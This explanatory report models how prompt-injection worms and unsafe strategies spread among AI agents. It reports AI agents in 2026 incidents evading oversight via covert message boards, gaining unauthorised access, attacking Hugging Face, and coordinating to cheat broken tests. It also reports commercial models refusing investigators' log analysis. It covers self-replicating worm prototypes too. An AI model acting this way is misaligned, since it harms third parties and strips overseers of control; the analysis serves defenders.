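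If training made agents ten times less likely to invent a prohibited shortcut, there would be about a tenth as many first cases, but R would stay the same once a shortcut reached other agents. A model developer who tests agents only on normal tasks could therefore miss most of the risk in a large fleet.

RogueHandoff-20 ends when the recipient acts or fails to act, so it can't show whether a strategy would keep spreading from agent to agent. Suppose 85% of recipients adopt a strategy and every agent that adopts it passes it on. If each hands its work to one other agent, R is 0.85 and the average outbreak ends after about seven agents. If each hands its work to two others, R is 1.7 and the outbreak can keep growing.

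The score also counts prohibited actions, but an agent might act on the strategy without passing it on, or recommend it to others without acting on it. To measure R, researchers would have to let the recipients write to further agents and record which agents read which messages.

### How often agents copy an attack onward

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, compromised assistants put the planted goal into 69% of the new files they wrote. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 83–86% of files, while Luna and Kimi did so about half as often.

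Multiplying copying by adoption gives the chance that one new file, read once by a clean agent, produces a new case. It is roughly 80% for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek and 30% for Luna and Kimi. To bring R above one, a compromised agent would therefore need only one or two such reads with GPT-OSS or DeepSeek, but more than three with Luna or Kimi. Luna and Kimi did better more because they left the attack out of what they wrote than because they rejected what they read, so a test that measured only adoption would have missed the larger effect.

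These copying rates depended on a service run by the attacker. A compromised assistant sent each new file to the service, which restored an intact copy of the attack before the file went to anyone else. An operator could stop this version of the attack by blocking agents from contacting unknown services.

The researchers tried an attack without the service on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 groups with two runs each. It reached 21% of assistants and got as far as a second assistant in 30% of runs and a third in 12%. When agents copied the attack, they usually did so fairly accurately, but they often left it out. It was missing from 32% of the files written by compromised agents at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. The researchers had searched only briefly for a good attack of this kind, so a determined attacker might do better.

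Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five hops and attributed most of the losses to rewording. When one agent had to retype the attack for the next, small changes accumulated. Changes did not accumulate when the compromised agent pointed its target to a web page or an add-on, because each target fetched the original.

If copies get worse with every hop, p falls as the outbreak proceeds, and a formula with a constant p predicts too many cases. If every agent fetches the same original, p may stay constant, but the attack then depends on a page, package or service that somebody can take down. Taking it down would interrupt every chain at once.

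OpenAI discovered on 27 June 2026 that its models would copy self-replicating injections, and described the finding on 25 September in the post *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. According to Cross, the email and file examples used research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and an example on Slack used GPT-5.5.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the attacking system had an explicit goal of making its target repeat the injection where others could read it. So the discovery shows that an attacker can induce these models to copy an injection, but not how often ordinary injections copy themselves. The published examples also end after one agent has made a copy, with no second agent to read it, so they can't be used to estimate R.

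### How often agents meet, and why growth was linear

In the 30-agent groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the number of compromised agents rose by about one every two time steps for most models, and somewhat more slowly for Luna, rather than continuing to double at a fixed interval.

The task schedule largely determined this pace. Each simulation planned about 190 tasks for 30 assistants over 60 steps, so an assistant received a task every nine or ten steps. The median time between an agent's compromise and the compromises it caused was ten steps. Agents with many readers tended to be compromised earlier, but mainly because they were scheduled for earlier and more frequent turns. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers were eventually compromised, compared with 92% of the others.

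Linear growth would give defenders much more time than exponential growth. At one new case every two steps, an outbreak takes 6 steps to grow from 3 agents to 6, 12 more to reach 12, and 24 more to reach 24. Each hour of delay adds the same number of cases, so a team that takes twice as long faces roughly twice as many. Under exponential growth, later hours add far more cases than earlier ones.

In the earlier example of a million agents, if the outbreak doubles every four hours and defenders notice it at 100 agents, it reaches the limit of 10,000 about 27 hours later. When they notice it, it is adding about 17 agents an hour. At that constant rate, it would take about 24 days to reach the same limit. Raising the limit tenfold would then give defenders roughly ten times as long, but with exponential growth it would give them only another 13 hours.

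A defender should not plan on those 24 days. The researchers attribute the straight line partly to the limited exchange of files and partly to the shrinking supply of clean agents, but the second cause would not slow the early spread in a large fleet. The runs began with three poisoned files among 30 agents, so a tenth of the population could be compromised almost immediately. An ordinary epidemic curve looks fairly straight between a tenth and most of the population, even after exponential growth. A million-agent fleet with three compromised agents would still have that earlier phase ahead of it.

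Limited file exchange would also slow the spread in a large fleet, but a larger fleet exchanges more files in total. At the same activity per agent, a million agents would read about 33,000 times as many files per step as 30 agents do. The extra volume wouldn't help the attack much if it had reached only one team, but if it had reached thousands, each team could add new cases at the same time.

The early R of 1.3 to 2.1 also reflects the design of the simulation. To avoid outbreaks that died out immediately or reached everyone too easily, the researchers arranged the schedule so that 65–80% of agents were within three hops of a starting point and every agent had at least two possible sources of exposure. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the schedule is not an estimate of how often office assistants exchange files.

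Agents may also be connected in ways their operators don't know about. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running agent tests, using code from 15 public repositories. With mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, two containers that looked separate shared a network, and the researchers passed three freshly generated markers from one to the other. With Harbor, another testing tool, each session had its own network and the direct connection failed. No AI model took part in these checks, so they show that agents in the mini-SWE-agent setup could reach each other but not whether any would try.

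Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers some evidence from real use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a January 2026 risk assessment by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, who counted 506 posts in 72 hours that carried injections aimed at AI readers, or about seven an hour. The count shows that people or agents were already posting such text where other agents could read it. It doesn't give the contact rate, which would require knowing how many agents read each post, or show whether any of them obeyed.

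How often agents visit such a site matters as much as how many posts they see. Suppose every agent visits once every four hours, at staggered times, and a newly compromised agent immediately writes one post. A reader then encounters a new post after two hours on average. If each post compromises an average of 1.5 readers, the number of compromised agents doubles about every three hours. If each post compromises an average of four, the number doubles about every 40 minutes, so defenders can have much less time between doublings than the four hours between an agent's visits.

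OpenClaw's size is easier to establish than its contact rate. Zhang and colleagues put it at more than 40,000 active installations in March 2026, with connections to over 50 messaging services. That total doesn't reflect contact rate, because an installation that answers only its owner counts the same as one in 20 busy group chats.

### How long agents stay compromised

Compromised agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* almost never recovered on their own. Across 1,473 of them, the planted goal and the instruction to pass it on both had memory retention rates of about 100% for as long as the researchers tracked them, up to 15 time steps. In the Agent Smith simulation, by contrast, newer images gradually pushed the harmful one out.

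If agents never recover, the recovery rate γ is zero and R0 = kp/γ has no upper limit. Even a very slow attack will then eventually compromise more than one other agent per case, as long as clean agents remain and nobody intervenes. A low contact rate gives defenders more time to clean compromised agents, but the agents still need to be cleaned.

But fifteen steps is a short period. An assistant that people use for months may summarise old notes, delete them or accumulate so many that it ignores individual notes. The simulation used OpenClaw's default memory file and did not test these possibilities.

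Restarting an agent may not remove the compromise either. The attack in *ClawWorm* wrote itself into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, so it would survive restarts until someone deleted it or restored a clean version of the file.

For unsafe strategies, researchers also have to decide what counts as recovery. When Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash truncated histories, it did no harm in any of 60 runs, but it also completed none of the tasks safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the task unresolved in the other 38. The recovery rate would be 100% if every harmless run counted, but zero if a run had to reach a safe outcome.

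None of these experiments measured how quickly an operator finds and cleans compromised agents. The 5% cleaned per cycle in AgentWorm's projection was an assumption. The missing measurement is probably the most serious gap, since R0 is inversely proportional to the cleaning rate, γ. If one company takes two days to clean an agent and another takes two weeks, the same attack has an R0 seven times as high at the second company.

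### Measured inputs and missing data

*Compositional Threat Analysis* distinguishes among controlled experiments, observations of real, unmodified software, and confirmed incidents, and does not assume that a success rate from one setting applies in another. By that standard, most of the figures below are starting points for an estimate. Only the Moltbook count comes from a live service, and it measures posts rather than compromised agents.

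| Input | Best available measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contact rate | One task every nine or ten steps in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, set by the researchers; 506 posts with injections in 72 hours on Moltbook | How many messages, posts and files from other agents a deployed agent reads per hour |
| Adoption of an attack | 69–100% in *Share-Borne AI Virus*; 64.5% of trials in *ClawWorm*; 2.94% on average in OpenAI's tests of Luna | Results for the strongest models against attacks tuned to them |
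| Adoption of an unsafe strategy | 40–95% after one handover, from Wu and colleagues | Adoption of strategies that agents invented themselves and shared naturally |
| Onward copying | 69% of new files with an outside service; about 35–68% without it, on a different model | Copying rates in live use and over longer chains |
| Time from one case to the next | Median of ten simulated steps | The same interval in minutes or hours |
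| Recovery without cleaning | None detectable over 15 steps | Retention over weeks or months |
| Recovery through cleaning | No measurement | Time to detect, isolate and clean an agent in a live deployment |
| R | 1.3–2.1 early in the 30-agent runs | Any value from a live deployment |

Operators could fill some of these gaps without waiting for an attack. Wu and colleagues recommend placing a fresh marker in one agent's environment and checking whether another agent can read it, during the same run and in later ones. Operators could also use their ordinary logs to count the files and messages that agents actually read from each other.

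A drill could measure the recovery rate, γ. The operator would plant a harmless, recognisable note in the memories of a random sample of agents, without warning the security team, and time how long the team took to find and remove each one. If removal took four days on average, γ would be 0.25 per day, and an attack would have an R0 above one if each compromised agent produced more than one new case every four days. The drill might underestimate the recovery rate for an attack that causes obvious damage, since users would report it, and overestimate it for one designed to hide.

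## How long the 2026 OpenAI agent incidents ran before they were stopped

Dates from two incidents in 2026 give some indication of how long an operator takes to find and stop misbehaving agents, which the experiments left out. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In the other, agents filled a German programmers' wiki with messages to each other. In the Hugging Face case, agents stuck on a test looked for ways to cheat and told other agents what they had found, with no outside attacker involved.

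### The first message board

The trouble began two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical incident report. Its research agents downloaded software packages from Artifactory, an internal store, so they wouldn't need direct access to the internet. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file its task required, so it left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from these notes.

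An internal team noticed some of the agents' activity in late May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the Artifactory store. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic the next day, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance.

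OpenAI acted after the agents' traffic knocked the store offline late on 4 July. Staff opened a security incident the next evening, took the store down and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours later. The rebuild wiped the board, closed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and removed a login that the agents shared. Agents had started a new board less than three days later.

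The repair probably failed so quickly in part because it didn't change the model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training the model behind most of the July activity on 11 June, while the first board was still accessible. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of unauthorised channels. Unlike a deployed agent, one still in training can learn lasting habits from what it reads and does, and deleting the messages doesn't undo those habits.

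### The second board and the break-in

Two researchers from METR, an AI-testing organisation, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that more than 50 agents joined the main July board within a few hours of its first message on the evening of 8 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part.

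On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and ran their first command there about eleven and a half hours later. By that afternoon, about 700 agents, most of those then active on the board, had joined the attack. They gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters within another 13 hours.

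The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted about 58 hours, from early Saturday 11 July to the afternoon of Monday 13 July, when the company cut their network access. The attack is often said to have run from 9 to 13 July, the period covered by Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That period starts too early to measure the company's response. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions, and some 4,900 of them took place on the first two days, before the agents had got into the production systems, according to daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

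OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led its staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's research systems. The next day, the staff asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen logins they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to a break-in to its systems.

The table gives the main dates, with times in UTC.

| | OpenAI, first board | OpenAI, second board | Hugging Face |
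|---|---|---|---|
| Activity begins | 12 May, 17:06 | 8 July, 16:01 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Staff notice something | About 26 May | 19 July, 12:03 | Probably 13 July |
| First effective action | 5 July, evening | 19 July, 17:37 | 13 July, by 14:14 |
| Further containment | Store rebuilt on 6 July | Test blocked on 20 July; last known version of the model family shut down on 29 July | Compromised machines rebuilt by 16 July |
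| Time from start to first effective action | 54 days | 11 days | About 58 hours |

### Where the time went

Staff took about two weeks to notice the first board. They took another 40 days to understand it and decide what to do, although at least two groups of staff had seen it by the end of June. Taking the store offline and rebuilding it took an evening, so building fixes faster would have saved only hours out of the 54 days.

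The second board went unnoticed for nearly 11 days, which was 98% of the delay. This was probably partly because the responders on 5 July had not fully understood the earlier outage. They treated it as a break-in to a package store and fixed the store. If they had also recognised that agents on separate tasks were coordinating, they would have had a reason to watch for a new board when the tests resumed.

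In the last 2% of the delay, the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A long delay in noticing gives agents time to prepare, so the hours after the alert can be the most damaging.

Full containment took even longer. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running. OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to account for every known copy, even though it owned the models and ran the machines.

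If Hugging Face's statement that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week" means Monday 13 July, at least 43 of its 58 hours also passed before it noticed. Several of its security tools had produced signals over the weekend, but nobody had raised the signals' priority or connected them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Operators who plan to use AI to speed up this analysis should check beforehand that the model will accept the material.

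### DSEWiki

The wiki episode took place on DSEWiki, a site that OpenAI did not control. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction from the site's revision histories, which identified about 18,000 posts by agents that described themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board.

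Lower counts put the total nearer 15,000. The gap may exist because a revision history keeps old versions of pages, so a count based on it can include repeated edits and deleted posts that a count of distinct messages would leave out. The total also depends on which posts one accepts as the work of OpenAI's agents. The disagreement hardly matters for timing. If the number of posts was growing exponentially, it would have risen from 15,000 to 18,000 in about a quarter of one doubling time.

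The wiki's administrators deleted posts by hand in June, and the public learned of the episode only later. The agents had made backup pages, so deleting a page did not necessarily remove its content. The administrators could not halt the agents or change the model.

Deleting by hand is also slow at this scale. Agents on the July board at OpenAI produced about 570 messages and files an hour on average. A person who deleted one every ten seconds without a break would remove only 360 an hour.

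The June deletion was the first action, but the number of posts doesn't provide the starting date needed to measure the response delay. At the July board's average rate, 1,200 agents would write 18,000 posts in about a day and a third, while 50 agents would need a month. We therefore can't tell from these totals whether noticing the posts or deciding to act took longer. OpenAI could have stopped the posts at their source, but only after connecting activity on someone else's website with its own agents. It was slow to make the same connection in the Hugging Face case.

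### Why these counts do not give a reproduction number

It isn't possible to estimate R from METR's totals alone. Suppose one agent started the July board and every other participant learned of it from an earlier one. The 1,200 participants then led to 1,199 new ones, an average of just under one each. Any outbreak that starts with one case and eventually ends has that same average, whether it lasts an hour or a year. Estimating R0 requires data on the early generations, including who learned from whom.

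It is also unclear how many agents learned of the board from other agents. Wu and colleagues list three possible ways agents found it: a hidden channel that carried the board's location, something common to the agents' tasks, and independent discovery. METR's transcripts support independent discovery for many of the first contacts. Agents with impossible tasks searched the package store for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents there.

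The impossible tasks were also a common cause of the agents' activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Removing the broken tasks might have prevented much of the activity without making any agent more resistant to persuasion.

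Once agents were on the board, however, they clearly influenced each other. One agent paused because it thought an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to go. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. This resembles the adoption of inherited work in RogueHandoff-20, except that nobody had staged this handover.

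Some agents read the board and refused to take part, so adoption was not automatic. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack. This share may understate adoption because some agents had probably finished their runs before the attack started. METR says the "vast majority" of those active on the afternoon of 11 July took part. However, some of them might have tried the same thing alone, so the 58% may also include agents that didn't adopt the idea from others.

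The shape of the growth could in principle show whether agents found a board independently or were recruited by others. The number of participants at first rises in a straight line if agents find the board independently, each at the same hourly rate, and exponentially if participants recruit others. But OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which would have pushed up the number of participants either way. Early on 12 July, many runs ended together for reasons METR could not establish, so the later fall in activity is poor evidence that any defence had brought R below one.

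The right defence depends on why most agents joined. If other agents recruited them, isolating the early participants would have prevented many later cases. If most found the board while looking for a way out of a broken task, isolation would have prevented few cases, and OpenAI would have needed to fix the tasks and close the channel. A sealed test could distinguish these explanations by giving identical agents the same impossible tasks and letting only half of them read what the others write.

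### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI mainly changed how it monitors agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. Before the incident, it monitored many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by earning rewards, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra models, it also requires monitoring of all other uses that involve tools.

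The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, responders knew about the board and let the run continue. The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, and this change could matter more than the extra monitoring.

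OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff would then have been alerted within about 36 hours of the new board's first message, instead of after nearly 11 days. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Even a response that took only an hour would have to start early, because the main board had more than 50 participants within a few hours.

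Some of the changes make agents less likely to join. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It also found that the standing instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The July tests had run without them, so OpenAI already had a strong protection it could have applied without retraining anything. But a lower rate of attacks on infrastructure doesn't show that agents would ignore a message board.

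Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's new limits still depended on people answering alerts, but in August the company was building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded.

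## What Internet worms show about patching speed

OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice their agents' first message board but only an evening to rebuild the store behind it. In the big Internet worm outbreaks, the delay was in installing the fix. The software maker had usually published one before the worm appeared, and the worm spread through machines whose owners had not installed the fix.

These worms were programs that copied themselves from machine to machine through flaws in ordinary software. Researchers have unusually good data on their spread because most worms found victims by trying Internet addresses at random. Researchers could watch a block of unused addresses, count the probes that arrived, and estimate how fast the worm was spreading across the rest of the Internet. This method doesn't work for AI agents, because they send their messages to particular recipients.

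### Four outbreaks

Moore, Paxson and colleagues timed Slammer's early growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) and compared it with Code Red's in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). Colleen Shannon and David Moore measured Witty a year later. WannaCry is harder to time because much of its spread was inside organisations' private networks.

| Worm | Doubling time | Machines infected | Head start for the fix | What ended the spread |
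|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 37 minutes | About 359,000 | One month | A stop date in its own code |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Six months | Congestion, then a lack of new victims |
| Witty, March 2004 | No reliable figure; most victims within about 45 minutes | About 12,000 | One day after the flaw became public | A lack of new victims; infected machines also crashed |
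| WannaCry, May 2017 | No reliable figure | Hundreds of thousands | Two months | A kill switch, after seven hours |

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. At its peak it infected 2,000 machines a minute, but its author had programmed it to stop spreading at the end of that day and bombard the White House website instead. The worm existed only in a machine's working memory, so a restart removed it, but an unpatched machine could then be reinfected. The worm re-emerged on 1 August.

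*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore and colleagues, reports that during the Code Red worm outbreak it took sixteen days for most of the affected machines to get the patch, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. In the month before the outbreak, the owners of almost 360,000 machines had not installed it.

The formula for gradual rollout of a fix shows that patching was hopeless once Code Red had started. If half the machines took about sixteen days to patch, that was around 620 times the worm's doubling time, and a ratio of only 10 is enough for an outbreak to grow about 800-fold.

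Slammer spread about 260 times faster than Code Red. Each copy was a single 404-byte packet that infected a vulnerable database server on arrival, so Slammer, unlike Code Red, didn't have to wait for a reply. An infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. After roughly three minutes, the worm had congested so many networks that its total scanning rate stopped rising.

Defenders had about 80 seconds to keep Slammer from reaching 1% of its eventual victims, according to the permitted-delay formula. Network operators responded quickly, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every susceptible machine.

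The operators were also lucky, because the worm used a network port that carried little important traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* warns that if the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm itself. Slammer carried no malicious payload, but it still disrupted cash machines, caused flight cancellations and affected an emergency call centre. Microsoft had released the patch in July 2002.

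Witty left defenders far less time to install a patch, because it appeared the day after the flaw became public. It attacked security products made by Internet Security Systems, so its victims had taken some trouble to protect themselves. It infected about 110 machines within the first ten seconds, too many for random scanning to explain, which suggests that the attacker had prepared the first targets. Starting with 110 infected machines instead of one skips almost seven doublings.

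WannaCry used an exploit (a working method of attack) developed by the US National Security Agency. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) describe the kill switch that stopped WannaCry as accidental. The worm checked for an unregistered web address before running, and a researcher shut it down by registering that address.

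The kill switch did not patch any machines, and in June another worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit. Halstead and Righetti put its damage at about $10 billion, ten times their figure for WannaCry. NotPetya also used stolen passwords, so one unpatched machine could give it access to patched machines on the same network.

The infection counts give only a minimum for the number of machines that lacked the patch when each worm arrived, not the share that had it. They also come from cases where patching failed. If nearly everyone installs a patch in time, there may be no outbreak to measure, so these four worms probably make patching look slower than it usually was.

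### How fast defenders had to react

Moore and colleagues expected developing and testing a patch to take days, which they thought was too slow to help during a worm outbreak. In *Internet Quarantine*, they therefore studied how well defenders could contain a worm by blocking its traffic.

Their simulation placed 360,000 vulnerable machines among the 4.3 billion possible Internet addresses. Each infected machine probed ten random addresses a second. The rate at which it found victims was therefore:

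β = rN/2³²

Here r is the number of probes per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² is the number of addresses. With Code Red's values, the simulation gave the limits already described, 20 minutes for a blacklist and two hours for a filter. The simulated worm spread faster than the measured one, which doubled every 37 minutes. At that slower rate, the permitted-delay formula gives a limit of about seven hours for the filter.

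Faster worms left defenders very little time. If each infected machine sent 100 probes a second, a blacklist had to react within 3 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and a filter within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even the filter had only 2 minutes. Slammer, which appeared the same year as the paper, averaged 4,000 probes a second, though it had fewer vulnerable machines to find. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had already predicted worms that could match Code Red's reach within minutes by choosing their targets in advance.

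All these times assume that every machine on the Internet takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues then used a map of the Internet from the day Code Red spread, which included about 339,000 of the machines it had infected. This time they let only some networks filter the worm, starting after two hours.

Filtering by a few large Internet providers contained the worm better than filtering by most customer networks. When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. When the 40 largest providers filtered traffic instead, it reached less than 5%. A large provider can filter both its own customers' traffic and traffic passing between other networks, and the top ten providers alone covered 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

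Partial coverage slows a worm without stopping it. The 100 largest providers covered 98.9% of the paths, so a worm restricted to the other 1.1% would spread about 90 times more slowly if those paths were evenly distributed. The simulated Code Red would then double about every 21 hours instead of every 14 minutes, giving defenders a day. A worm ten times as fast would double about every two hours. In the simulations, such a worm could reach 18% of the machines within a day even if the 100 providers reacted in under a second.

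*Internet Quarantine* also discusses a proposal by Matthew Williamson to limit how often each machine can contact addresses it has not contacted before. If every machine had such a limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little inconvenience to most users. The permitted delay would grow by the same factor, rising from about seven hours to three days for Code Red but remaining under 15 minutes for Slammer.

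### Why mass worms became rarer

Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti say that better security has since made this much harder and that states have carried out the recent major attacks.

In August 2004, Microsoft's second service pack for Windows XP turned on a firewall by default and pushed users towards automatic updates. The firewall refused connections that the machine had not asked for, so it could stop a worm like Slammer from reaching a vulnerable program even if defenders did not yet know about the flaw. Home routers had a similar effect, and later versions of Windows made many memory flaws harder to exploit.

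Hiding machines from a worm that scans at random reduces the number it can infect and also slows its spread, because β depends on N, the number of vulnerable machines the worm can reach. If firewalls hide 90% of them, the worm has a tenth as many potential victims and takes ten times as long to double. Code Red would have doubled about every six hours instead of every 37 minutes. Automatic updates also reduce N, by making machines invulnerable instead of unreachable.

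Attackers' motives changed at about the same time as defences improved. Someone who wants to rent out hijacked machines or steal from their owners has good reason to avoid a worm that crashes networks and makes the news. The fall in the number of worms therefore can't show how much each change contributed.

In 2017, attackers released two huge worms within about two months of obtaining the NSA's leaked exploit. At least some attackers had evidently been willing to release a worm and had lacked only the means. But states launched both attacks, so they provide little evidence about whether the individual hackers of 2003 would have continued if releasing worms had stayed easy. The people Halstead and Righetti surveyed also disagreed substantially about how willing states are to launch such attacks.

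It is easier to argue that firewalls limited worms than that automatic updates did, because a blocked connection stops a worm whatever its author wants. Automatic updates had long been normal when WannaCry appeared, two months after the patch, yet it still infected hundreds of thousands of machines.

### Worms that devise their own attacks

A patch was decisive against Slammer because the worm exploited a single vulnerability. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Jonas Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, describes a prototype that instead devises a separate attack for each machine. The team tested it in fifteen week-long runs on a network of 33 virtual machines.

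The researchers had planted weaknesses in these machines. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry used. Others were problems that no software maker can patch, such as default passwords and careless configuration. Only 44% of attempts gained administrator access, and the rest failed mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code. But when one copy of the worm failed against a machine, another could try later with a different approach. In an average run, the worm reached about 20 machines, or 62% of the network.

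The researchers did not patch anything during the runs, so they did not directly test whether the worm survives patching. But patching any one flaw would have protected only the machines that the worm infected through that flaw. Copies on other machines could also attack a cleaned machine again.

The prototype was slow, making hundreds of calls to its language model for each target. It took about five days to spread from one machine to about 16, half the network. That is an average doubling time of roughly 30 hours, though the growth was closer to linear than exponential.

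At that speed, patching during the outbreak becomes worthwhile. If defenders needed sixteen days to fix half the machines, as in 2001, the ratio in the rollout formula would be about 13 and the worm would easily outpace patching. If they could fix half in a day, the ratio would be below one and the number of infected machines would fall from the start. But they would have to fix many different weaknesses in that day and also clean the infected machines. Guan and colleagues expect the worm to spread faster as models and hardware improve.

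The prototype could also use flaws published after its model's training ended. On three extra machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, the researchers supplied a document containing published attack instructions, so the result shows how quickly a worm can apply what others have written, not that it could derive an attack from a patch. Defenders had at least a month between patch and outbreak for each of Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry. A worm that picked up new instructions automatically could leave them about as little time as Witty did.

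The prototype had an easy network to attack. Every machine had at least one usable weakness and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the network deliberately vulnerable and points out that defenders can still break a worm's path by dividing up the network, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating machines and patching. Guan and colleagues acknowledge most of this. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had spent as long on each machine it couldn't infect as on each one it could, the spread might have taken about ten times as long.

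But the researchers chose some of the limits. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor, and they gave the worm no means of hiding. The experiment therefore understates what a determined attacker could build, although it also overstates how easily this worm would spread through a defended company.

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said of another replication experiment that large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and that copying that much data across a monitored network would look suspicious. This is a good argument against worms that carry the largest models, but a weaker one against worms that carry small models. A model with 9 billion parameters can fit into about 5 gigabytes, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can transfer in under seven minutes.

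Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested models of about that size for Anthropic. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed for replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in, completed the whole process, as did stronger models.

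These tests were simplified, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that some security steps had been removed. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Matching that result in the simplified test would still be some way from spreading through real homes.

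Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to double over a period of days. With a doubling time of two days, it would take about 40 days to grow from one device to a million. Shutting down a central service would not stop it, so those 40 days would help only if people used them to fix or disconnect devices. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) notes that smart televisions and ovens get patches less often than computers do, so they are unlikely to be fixed in time.

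Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, says the threat is less novel than it seems. That is a fair description of how the worm spreads, and many of the old defences still apply. The new difficulty is that defenders can't list in advance all the flaws the worm might use.

### Estimates of the damage

An attacker could also use AI to write an ordinary worm that contains a fixed exploit and no language model. Such a worm might be harder to stop than the Toronto prototype, because it wouldn't have to wait for a model to analyze each target and could spread at roughly Slammer's speed.

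Halstead and Righetti studied this danger at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, focusing on worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They think the hardest part is developing what they call an elite exploit, which spreads without user action, gives the attacker extensive control and works against widely used software. In their scenario, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months of full-time work.

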